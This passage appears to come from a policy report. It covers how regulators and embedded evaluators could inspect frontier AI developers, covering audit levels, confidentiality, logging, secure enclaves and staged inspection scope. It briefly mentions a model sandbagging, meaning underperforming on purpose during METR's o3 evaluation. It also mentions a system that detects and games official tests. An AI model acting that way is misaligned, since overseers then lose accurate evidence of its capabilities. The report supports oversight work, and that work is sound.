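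| Moderate | Part of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; compute and decision records; staff in several departments, over months | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| High | The weights of every model; detailed logs; safety-related messages; any system or decision they choose, over years | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
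| Very high | Tamper-evident records throughout the company; inspections at short notice by several independent teams, continuously | New methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

An auditor working at the limited level would take most of the company's statements at face value, and so would probably accept the manager's word that the test was complete. At the moderate level, the auditor would find the unfinished test if it was in the sample. Everything the company does is presumed to be within scope only at the high level and above.

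Brundage and colleagues call the top two levels, high and very high assurance, infeasible for now. Both would require a reliable account of all the company's compute, which is technically difficult, and very high assurance would also require ways to prove that nobody had altered the chips or the logs. High assurance also calls for several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the developer, and very high assurance would probably require government involvement. In January 2026 they guessed that high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, if serious investment began soon, at a cost of several million dollars a year.

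In the meantime they recommend limited assurance as a minimum for advanced AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Neither level would reliably catch a company that set out to deceive its auditors. Even at the very high level, they would reward insiders who reveal undeclared compute, so employees' complaints would still be needed with better audits.

### Evaluators inside the company

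In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI made a similar promise. That month Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as the company's first embedded evaluator. Faculty's staff would be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions, talk to employees and check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

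Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

These six people could, in principle, trace a safety decision from the underlying rule to the model's release and then examine the same manager's other approvals without asking for a wider scope. The ban on architecture details would hardly hinder them, but the exception for privileged information might if the company's lawyers had advised on whether to release the model.

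Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluator, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Neither of the two Reuters reports from October describes a comparable agreement at OpenAI.

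Evaluators with deeper access tend to be less independent. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita questions Faculty's independence in *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* ("The firm that checks Anthropic is doubly dependent on it"), pointing out that Anthropic pays Faculty and also works with its owner, Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This investment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

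UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the METR arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, since a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may publish. The arrangements also differ in size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a whole laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Krell works for a vendor and offers no measurements, but six people seem unlikely to be able to review every important decision.

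### The dispute over publishing results

What evaluators may publish was still in dispute a few days before the METR announcement. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had called for their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. The article relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks and cited a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

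Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The companies legitimately worry that evaluators who have seen one laboratory's secrets might carry them to a rival. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing evaluators from working in two laboratories at once. But an observer could discourage an engineer from mentioning a skipped test. And if the ban applied to whole organisations, an evaluator might depend on a single developer for its income, which Brundage and colleagues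 want auditors to avoid.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September lists independent evaluation as a safety measure but does not describe how it should work.

METR's agreement with Anthropic addresses part of the letter. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. These cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publicly contest a redaction without revealing the redacted content. This is a real improvement on the terms at OpenAI, which could redact anything not already public. But the terms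 are still contractual, and Anthropic chooses which evaluators get them.

### Would regular audits make narrow inspections safer?

The main risk of limiting an inspection to a complaint is resolving the complaint but missing a wider failure. That risk would be lower if independent auditors had recently examined the whole company. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the federal FRONTIER Act would require them nationally.

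The arithmetic only partly supports this. Suppose the developer signs off 300 tests a year and an auditor examines 20 of them at random. If 30 of the 300 were incomplete, the auditor would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. The chance would fall to 19 percent if three were incomplete, and to about 7 percent if the evaluator's test was the only one. Regular audits are therefore likely to find common failures but will usually miss rare ones. An employee who saw a rare failure can identify it directly, so audits and employee reports work better together than either does alone.

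These figures depend on the auditor drawing the sample from a complete list and being able to recognise an incomplete test. At OpenAI the first transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and a list of sign-offs could have similar gaps. An auditor who relied on managers' reports and did not open the cluster logs might examine the unfinished test and pass it.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, with further reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident. They want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A credible report of a false sign-off should also prompt a review, at least of any conclusion that relied on the company's sign-offs.

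A clean audit could make narrow inspections less safe. A developer might cite it to argue that inspectors have no reason to look further, and an overworked regulator might be glad to agree. But the audit may have covered a different model and given only limited assurance. Or the evaluator may have needed the developer's permission to publish, in which case the absence of published criticism is weak evidence that the evaluator found no problems.

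A regulator should therefore give weight to an audit only if it can read the full report and see which decisions the auditor sampled. It could then inspect the sign-off in the complaint and choose its own small sample from the 280 decisions the auditor had not examined.

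## Protecting secrets and limiting the use of what inspectors find

An inspector who samples 20 sign-offs may also see approval threads that mention an unreleased product, a customer's name or a lawyer's advice. A smaller sample makes this less likely but cannot prevent it, so the law also has to limit how officials handle what they see.

### Five kinds of sensitive material

The theft of a model's weights is probably the hardest loss to repair, because the thief can run the model indefinitely and train away its safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train and that theft also raises national security concerns. The simplest safeguard is for inspectors never to hold a copy, and to run their tests on the developer's premises using computers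 with no outside connection. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. METR's staff have since worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so that judgement seems out of date, at least where the developer agrees.

Some information can leak without anyone copying a file. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the numerical scores a model gives its possible outputs can reveal details of its internal structure. They suggest preventing this with legal agreements and, more tentatively, with software that recognises the systematic queries such an attack needs.

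Trade secrets include a model's design and training methods, and the main danger is that a rival learns them. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a single method could be worth a lot. In the case of the unfinished test, redaction would protect most of these secrets, because inspectors need to know only when the job ran, which checkpoint it tested and how many questions it reached. The developer could black out the rest.

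Redaction doesn't work when inspectors need the secret itself as evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe two alternatives. Clean rooms are isolated environments for studying sensitive material, and clean teams are groups whose members see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Team members will still remember what they read, so they would also need limits on the jobs they take next.

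Users' personal data needs different treatment because the people its disclosure could harm have no say in the inspection. Someone may have told a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. Inspectors could examine the unfinished test without seeing customers' conversations, because staff wrote its questions. If a complaint concerned harmful answers to customers, the developer could remove names and account numbers before sharing the conversations, although people often identify themselves in what they type. Training data can also contain private material. Inspectors could ask whether a dataset includes a particular item without browsing the rest, but Bucknall and colleagues think this would probably not be enough for a broad search for harmful content.

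Lawyer-client privilege keeps requests for legal advice confidential. If inspectors could read a manager's email asking a lawyer whether skipping a test was legal, managers might stop asking. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The manager could therefore keep the email private, but attaching a compute cluster's log to it would not shield the log from inspectors.

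A neutral reviewer, such as a judge or a court-appointed lawyer, can decide which documents are privileged. That way inspectors don't read privileged material while sorting it, and the decision isn't left to the developer's lawyers, who might claim too much. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit objected when prosecutors used their own "filter team" to sort a law firm's emails, because it thought privilege decisions belonged to the courts.

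EU competition law has a similar procedure but a narrower privilege. In *Akzo Nobel* (2007), the General Court held that a company can refuse to let inspectors even glance at a disputed document, which they must then seal in an envelope until the company has had time to go to court. But the Court of Justice confirmed in 2010 that advice from in-house lawyers is not privileged, and its earlier case law protects only advice from independent lawyers qualified to practise in Europe. Advice from a developer's lawyers in San Francisco might therefore be unprotected in an EU inspection. The implementing regulation on model evaluations contains no rule on privilege, so a court would probably look to these cases.

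Classified work is the hardest to handle, because even a project's existence may be secret. Officials with security clearance could inspect it, but a European official is unlikely to have clearance for American military work. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which avoids some conflicts but does not help much with a cluster that runs both classified and other work. If the developer reports only total chip-hours for classified jobs, it could hide an undeclared training run in that total, so a cleared official from another agency would have to confirm the figure.

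### The EU's confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. The European Commission's *Recital 167* lists the interests at stake, including trade secrets, national security, classified information and the integrity of legal proceedings. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology trade association's response to the draft implementing regulation, stresses that Article 78(2) allows officials to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. As enacted in 2024, the provision also requires them to delete the data when they no longer need it.

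Article 78 mainly controls what officials do with secrets, and the implementing regulation expressly lets officials request source code and weights. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), published a year before the regulation was adopted, argued that Article 78 lets companies obstruct regulators by claiming trade secrecy. That now seems too strong, but a developer can still argue that a particular file is not "strictly necessary", and the dispute could delay an evaluation.

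The rules for outside experts became stricter between the March 2026 draft and the final text. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, had objected that experts did not have to declare conflicts of interest (Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*). The final text requires this. Developers can also submit reasoned objections to an expert, as CCIA Europe had wanted, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria, a standard few objections will meet.

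Experts must keep appropriate security measures in place throughout their appointment. The EU treaties' duty of professional secrecy also applies to them, even after the work ends. Uuk had asked for a 12-month ban on experts joining a developer afterwards, so that nobody could earn a job with a favourable report, but the final text does not include one. It also does not stop one expert from evaluating competing developers, which worried CCIA Europe. A ban on this would be hard to apply while so few people can do the work.

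Secrets can also leak through the European Commission's case file. A developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence, but the file may hold documents from a rival, a customer or the owner of a rented cluster. Under the Commission's regulation, the developer gets access only after the Commission sends its preliminary findings, and then receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with secrets redacted.

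The complete, unredacted file normally goes only to a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. They may not show the documents to the developer, and may use them only in the case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. For up to three years after the investigation, they must promptly report taking a job with the developer or one of its competitors. The regulation places no equivalent duty on experts who have examined a model's weights for the Commission, and this omission is hard to justify.

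A company that wants its secrets redacted may have to justify each claim and supply a version of the document that others can read. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. If the Commission rejects the claim, the company has one week to object, and the Commission can then order disclosure no sooner than a week after notifying the company. CCIA Europe considered one week too short for a large number of documents, but the final text kept that deadline.

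The same file could expose the evaluator who reported the unfinished test. Uuk asked for a rule keeping complainants' identities confidential, mainly to protect companies that depend on a developer's model. The final regulation protects the "confidential information of any natural or legal person", which could include her name. But her report might still reach the developer's outside lawyers in full. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional circumstances, if the likely harm to whoever submitted it outweighs its importance to the defence.

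### Switching off the developer's logs

The computers that run a model can record who connected, what they asked and how the model answered. Article 2(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission require a developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

The main reason is to stop the developer from learning what officials are testing. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the car's software detected official tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and reduced emissions only during those tests. An AI developer would find this easier, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model.

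Questions can also leak by accident if a log ends up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Uuk called the logging rule proportionate.

CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop it. Developers use logs to detect intruders, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to secure models with systemic risk. Data protection or financial regulators may require the same logs. If somebody stole the weights during an evaluation, a developer without logs might be unable to show who did it. An official could also use the access for another purpose without leaving a trace, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own record.

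The final text is slightly milder than the draft, which would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" the logging, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A developer can now presumably pause its logging software without uninstalling it.

To keep its test secret, the Commission needs to hide the questions and answers, whereas the developer's security depends mostly on knowing who connected, when, and how much data left the building. The Commission is supposed to disable logging only where necessary, so it could stop logging the questions and answers but keep the connection and data transfer records. A neutral third party could hold an encrypted copy of everything and open it only if somebody alleged misuse. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an intermediary who can see the whole evaluation, although developers would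 have to give up some control.

Officials might not need the power to hide the unfinished test's questions from the developer, because the developer wrote them. Secrecy would matter if officials added their own questions to find out whether the developer had trained the model to pass the old ones.

### Testing a model when neither side trusts the other

When a developer says it has switched off its logs, officials may have no way to check. Trask and colleagues tried to solve this with a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt the data in memory and sign a short code identifying the software they are running. Each side checks the code before sending anything. The developer then sends its weights, and the evaluator sends its questions. The enclave runs only programs that both have approved, then releases the results and shuts down.

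In a pilot published in November 2026, evaluators used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions that no model had processed. This was a considerable advance on a 2024 trial by the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which used the much older GPT-2 and five rows of data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the 2024 trial took under two hours once the model and data were in place. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing time.

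The pilot still required trust. The evaluators agreed to go ahead although they could not fully inspect some proprietary code that Google's model used. They also relied on Google's services to verify the chip's signed report, although Google owned both the model and the cloud. Larger models would need many linked chips. Because both sides approve the programs in advance, an enclave suits a fixed test better than an investigation in which each answer prompts a new question.

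### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms control inspectors have faced a similar conflict between verification and secrecy. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any suspected facility, declared or undeclared, in another member state. Like a complaint inspection, this kind of inspection starts with an accusation. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the terms. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, includes Part X of the annex.

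The request must identify the site, the suspected violation and the relevant treaty provisions. The inspectors and the inspected state then negotiate how much access to allow at each place within the site. The state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, and may protect its national security. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to enter only a share of the buildings, which they pick at random.

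If the state covers an object, it must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to conceal a violation. The inspectors should start with the least intrusive method they find acceptable, and their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received.

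Some of these measures would work for software better than others:

| Treaty measure | Possible equivalent at an AI developer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cover equipment | Black out training settings in a log | A covered machine still has a visible size and shape, but a blacked-out line could contain anything |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Run a program that reports only whether each required test reached its last question | Inspectors must trust the program and the log |
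| Choose buildings at random | Choose sign-offs at random | The developer's list may be incomplete |
| Look in from the doorway | Read one redacted record in full on the developer's screen | One record reveals little about the others |
| Monitor vehicles leaving the site | Record deletions and large transfers of data | Data can leave by many routes |
| Log off computers | None | The computers hold the evidence |

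An inspector standing in a doorway can often rule out a chemical weapons plant, because such a plant needs tanks, pipes and ventilation. Nobody can rule out a file's relevance without reading it, so an AI regulator should ask developers for more than a reasonable effort to show that what they withhold is irrelevant. If a developer blacks out part of a log, for example, a neutral reviewer could read the hidden lines and confirm that they do not concern the test.

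The treaty's timetable would also be too slow. The inspected state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach its border, so an AI regulator on the same timetable would first need an order to preserve the logs.

Managed access is also less proven than its reputation suggests. States have apparently never used the challenge procedure, and Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called it "uncharted territory" 23 years after the treaty took effect. Managed access was a compromise between sovereign states, and a regulator with the power to issue fines could set more of the terms itself.

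### Evidence of a different violation

Treaty inspectors may not seek or document information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, or keep irrelevant material they have collected by mistake. The same rule would reassure an AI developer, but it could be dangerous. Suppose an inspector checking the cluster log for the unfinished test notices that a former employee's account copied a checkpoint last week. Because nobody has complained about stolen weights, she would have to ignore it.

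Article 75a(8) of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the use of information collected under that article to the purposes of the Act. This would still let the AI Office act on evidence of poor security, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to secure them. But Article 75a covers only AI systems, so its limit would not apply to records obtained through an Article 91 request or a model evaluation under Article 92.

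The competition cases would probably supply the missing rule on how inspectors' findings may be used. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may use what it finds in an inspection only for the purposes it stated. But it may open a new inquiry into something it came across by chance, a rule the Court repeated in *Deutsche Bahn*.

Other agencies may also want the log. A data protection authority would be interested if the former employee also took customers' conversations, and the police might investigate the theft. Article 75a(7) requires the AI Office to share what its outside experts and auditors find with the relevant national authorities, but the limit on use still applies. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use the Commission's competition files as evidence. They did not have to ignore what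 they had learned, though, and could open their own investigations. A court might read Article 75a(8) more strictly, because it allows information to be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation".

Article 78, as enacted, preserves duties under national criminal law, so confidentiality need not prevent a report to the police. It also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to adequate confidentiality arrangements. Without such an arrangement, the AI Office could not simply forward the log to California's Attorney General.

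American law has no single rule on when information given to one agency can be used by another. The FTC can give documents it obtained by compulsory demand to other federal and state law enforcement agencies if those agencies certify that they will keep the documents confidential and use them only for official law enforcement. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use answers that a company officer had given in a civil case, but it distinguished civil cases that the government brings solely to gather evidence for a prosecution. A developer's answers to one agency may therefore reach another unless the AI statute forbids it.

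A statute could let officials tell another agency what they found but bar them from handing over the records. The second agency would have to demand the records itself, and the developer could object. This would discourage agencies from using an AI inspection to get around limits on their own powers. The delay from a second demand would be acceptable for an old breach of consumer law but not for a theft in progress, so an inspector who sees someone stealing model weights should be able to warn the developer and the police the same day.

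## Narrow, company-wide and staged access compared

Confidentiality rules reduce the harm a broad inspection can do, but a regulator still has to decide how broad the inspection should be. Under a narrow rule, the evaluator's complaint would let inspectors examine only the unfinished test. Under a company-wide rule, any valid complaint would open the whole developer to inspection. Under a staged rule, inspectors would start with the complaint and could look further if they made certain findings.

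Most arguments about access to AI developers concern either the EU's plans for testing models, which trade associations objected to, or routine audits, which researchers were designing. The arguments about employees' complaints come mainly from workplace safety law, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### The case for keeping to the complaint

Some American judges, including Martin in *Trinity*, limit inspections prompted by complaints because they worry about harassment. The same concern would apply to AI, because an official who disliked a developer could wait for any complaint and then use it to open every file.

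Employers also fear speculative searches. Fisher Phillips' *Dealing with OSHA’s New Enforcement Landscape* (2016) gives the example of an employee who complains of heat stress. The employer agrees to a visit about heat, and OSHA then asks for several years of documents on electrical safety, fall protection, noise and training. The article also describes a real case, *Central Transport*, in which OSHA inspected one site and then tried to make the company correct industrial truck hazards at 170 others. Fisher Phillips advises employers, so it has a reason to make OSHA sound aggressive. Still, an AI regulator could plausibly visit a developer about one test and also collect its security and copyright records.

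The third concern is leaks. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that the EU's rules should not give outsiders any access to a model's weights. It cited a RAND report listing 38 ways to attack weights, and warned that governments with weaker security might copy a European demand for access. CCIA Europe (2026) wanted officials to start with documents, then query the model through a controlled connection, and seek deeper access only as a last resort. It said that giving officials the same access as employees would set "a dangerous precedent".

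The trade associations object mostly to the depth of inspectors' access. Inspectors could read the other five models' test records without seeing any weights, so these objections are a poor reason to ignore those records.

BSA also claims that controlled queries, joint testing and secure computing environments could meet all the AI Office's objectives. Uuk disagrees, citing METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing.

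The objection about speculative searches is harder to answer. But if the developer decides which records relate to the complaint, inspectors may only be checking the developer's account of events. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes a description of such an evaluation as "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". The paper is about private verifiers, but a regulator would have the same problem. METR found that OpenAI's first search had missed most of the relevant activity, even though the company was cooperating.

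### The case for opening the whole company

A developer facing a narrow inspection knows which records to alter. The manager who signed off the unfinished test could change only that approval. Inspectors might also need evidence of a wider fault before they could look for one. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem with models that developers use only internally. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish jurisdiction, but it cannot demand that information until it has jurisdiction.

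Several models may also share a fault, and the complainant may have seen only part of it. An inspector who looked only at the unfinished test might blame a careless manager when the cause was the approval system. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors".

These arguments support broad access, but none of the people making them proposes a company-wide inspection after every valid complaint. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may focus on particular subjects, as long as audits across the industry together cover everything. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in a September letter for mandatory independent audits, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter did not discuss the scope of complaint inspections.

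Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei has proposed a legal requirement for developers to host independent evaluators with "employee-like access". He published the proposal on 30 November 2026. The evaluators would have broad access at all times, so they would not have to wait for a complaint.

Workplace law provides closer precedents for a company-wide rule. The Seventh Circuit allowed a full inspection in *Burkart Randall*, and OSHA guidance from October 2015 let its staff check poultry plants for a broad range of hazards regardless of what had prompted the visit, according to Fisher Phillips.

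A company-wide rule could lead a regulator to accept fewer complaints. If accepting one meant spending months at a developer, officials would probably want more proof first, and a vague but honest complaint might lead to no inspection. Developers would also have much more reason to dispute whether each complaint was valid.

Broader access does not guarantee a more careful inspection. A team with 30 working days could spend all of them on one model or five days on each of six models. Some evidence would still be out of reach, because the companies that use a developer's models hold their own logs and incident records.

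### Widening the inspection in stages

Staged access has support from people who otherwise disagree. Martin's procedure uses a second warrant to extend an inspection to more places, while CCIA Europe proposes a sequence of steps that give progressively deeper access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to "adjust scope as issues emerge".

Versions of staged access differ in who would decide whether to expand it. If the developer had to consent to each expansion, staged access would be little better than narrow access. If the inspectors alone could decide, it might differ from company-wide access only in requiring some extra paperwork.

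Staged access also gives the developer warning that inspectors may soon ask for more. Inspectors can find grounds for expanding their access only in the records they see first, so those records should include a few facts about the whole company. For the unfinished test, inspectors could start with the complete record of that test and a list of the start times, stop times and approvals of all other dangerous-capability tests from the past year. The list would serve the same purpose as the injury records in *Trinity*.

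### The unfinished test under four rules

Suppose again that the job stopped after 400 of the test's 1,000 questions. The same manager also approved an unfinished test of a second model, but nobody has reported it.

| Rule | Records opened | Records closed | Violation that inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to the complaint | The framework, plan, log, outputs and sign-off for one test | The manager's other approvals, the other five models, all weights, and other work on both clusters | The unfinished test of the second model |
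| Company-wide on any valid complaint | Tests, approvals and weights for all six models; safety messages; the developer's records from both clusters | Privileged advice and other customers' work on the rented cluster | A brief or well-hidden fault that inspectors had no time to find |
| EU test of access suited to the objective | Records necessary for the stated purpose, and one model, down to its weights if the evaluation needs them | Other models and records outside the stated purpose | The second unfinished test, if the purpose mentions only the first |
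| Staged expansion | At first, everything about one test and a list of the others; then the full records of irregular tests | Weights, unless officials need to repeat a test; unrelated work on both clusters | A test that ran for the full time but used the wrong questions |

Under the narrow rule, inspectors would prove the violation alleged in the complaint. The developer might pay a fine and repeat the test, but the second model would remain in use without having been fully tested.

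Under the company-wide rule, inspectors would probably find the second test. They would also be able to examine the weights of six models. These are the most sensitive files, but they would be almost useless for investigating this complaint because they would not show who had approved what.

The outcome under EU law depends largely on how officials word their request. The European Commission's final text ties the scope of access to the purpose of the evaluation, which BSA had complained the draft regulation did not do. But officials would get the logs and sign-offs through a separate Article 91 request, and they would probably find the second test only if that request stated a purpose broad enough to cover it.

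The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A developer that hid the second test could not rely on the case staying closed, but somebody would first have to discover the test.

Under staged expansion, the list would show that a second job had ended long before its planned finish and that the same manager had approved it. Inspectors could then ask for that test's outputs and approval, and for a random sample of the manager's other sign-offs. They would need access to the second model itself only if they wanted to repeat its test. In this case, inspectors would find as much as they would under the company-wide rule, and the developer would have to expose much less. Staged expansion would work less well if the developer had faked the times on the list.

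### How much a narrow inspection can reveal

An example with invented figures illustrates what officials can infer from the first stage, since nobody has measured the real rates for AI developers. Suppose that 10 percent of such complaints reflect a company-wide fault, and that a narrow inspection finds a violation in 90 percent of those cases and in 20 percent of the others.

Of 1,000 complaints, 100 would reflect a company-wide fault, and inspectors would find a violation in 90 of those. They would also find a violation in 180 of the other 900 cases. The chance of a company-wide fault after a finding is therefore:

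90 / (90 + 180) = 33%

Inspectors would find nothing in the remaining 730 cases, of which 10 would involve a company-wide fault. The chance after no finding is therefore:

10 / (10 + 720) = 1.4%

Concealment makes a clean result much less reassuring. If it cut the detection rate from 90 percent to 50 percent, inspectors would find nothing in 50 of the 100 company-wide cases. The chance of a company-wide fault after a clean result would rise to 50 / 770, or 6.5 percent.

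| Assumption changed | Chance of a company-wide fault after a finding | Chance after no finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.4% |
| 2% of complaints reflect a company-wide fault | 8.4% | 0.3% |
| 30% of complaints reflect a company-wide fault | 66% | 5.1% |
| Inspectors find a violation in 50% of the other cases | 17% | 2.2% |
| Concealment cuts detection from 90% to 50% | 22% | 6.5% |

If employees' complaints are usually accurate, a confirmed violation is weaker evidence about the rest of the company, because inspectors would often confirm violations that were only local, as the fourth row shows. A rule that opened the whole company to inspectors after any confirmed violation would then lead to many unnecessary searches. Officials would do better to look for findings that suggest a shared cause.

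### When widening is worth the cost

Widening an inspection is worthwhile if the chance of a company-wide fault, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds the burden of looking, which includes inspectors' time, disruption and the risk of a leak. This assumes, for simplicity, that the wider inspection always finds the fault.

Suppose widening the inspection costs $1 million in total, and the fault creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cause $1 billion in damage. Finding the fault is then worth $10 million, so officials should widen the inspection if the probability of a fault is above 10 percent. Under the original assumptions, they should widen it after a finding but not after a clean result. The same holds if the developer conceals evidence, because the probability of a fault after a clean result is then 6.5 percent, which is still below 10 percent.

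If the chance of disaster were 2 percent, finding the fault would be worth $20 million, and officials should widen the inspection whenever the probability of a fault is above 5 percent. If the developer conceals evidence, widening would then be worthwhile whatever the narrow inspection found, so officials might as well begin with a company-wide inspection.

With the original assumptions, staging makes sense when finding the fault is worth between 3 and 73 times the cost of widening access. Officials should never widen access below that range and always widen it above. With concealment, the range shrinks to about 5 to 15 times the cost. Small changes in guesses about rare disasters can therefore change the answer, so officials should not treat such a calculation as proof that they need every file.

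The calculation supports cheap checks more firmly. Suppose that listing the times and approvals of every test costs $50,000 and would reveal half of all company-wide faults, and that finding a fault is worth $10 million. The list is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a company-wide fault is above 1 percent. After a clean inspection that probability is still 1.4 percent, so officials could reasonably ask for the list in every case.

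### Findings that could trigger expansion

A law or warrant could name the findings that would let inspectors go further, and limit what each one opens.

| Finding | What inspectors would have to show | What would open | What would stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered records | A mismatch between two records that the developer cannot adequately explain within a day | The same kinds of record for related tests, plus logs of access and deletion | Weights and unrelated research |
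| A shared tool or team | The software, person or approval step behind the fault also serves other models | Test records for every model affected | Those models' weights and training data |
| A repeated fault | At least two unfinished tests in a random sample of 20 | All test approvals from the past year, and messages about test deadlines | Other subjects, such as defences against hackers |

Altered records could be stronger evidence of a company-wide fault than the original violation. Suppose, again for illustration, that 10 percent of complaints reflect such a fault, and that inspectors find altered records in 30 percent of those cases and 2 percent of the others. Finding altered records would then raise the probability of a company-wide fault from 10 percent to about 63 percent. Missing records are weaker evidence because honest organisations lose them too, so the developer should have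 a chance to explain the gap before the inspection expands.

One more unfinished test would be too little evidence of a repeated fault. If accidents left 2 percent of an otherwise careful developer's tests unfinished, a random sample of 20 from a large number of tests would contain at least one unfinished test about 33 percent of the time, but two or more only about 6 percent of the time. If 20 percent of the tests were unfinished, the sample would contain two or more about 93 percent of the time. Requiring two would avoid most false alarms and still usually catch a common fault.

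Officials should not always close a case when the first stage finds no problems. Ganz and Koch recommend letting whistleblowers contribute to investigations, though they take no position on scope. Before closing the case, officials could ask the evaluator whether the developer had left out any record she knew about. If she could identify one, that might satisfy the test for missing records. Officials would have to word their next request carefully to avoid exposing her.

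Officials could also select some developers at random for wider checks. In the United States, they should choose from all large developers, not only those whose employees have complained, to avoid the flaw in OSHA's plan in *Trinity*.

### Who should approve an expansion

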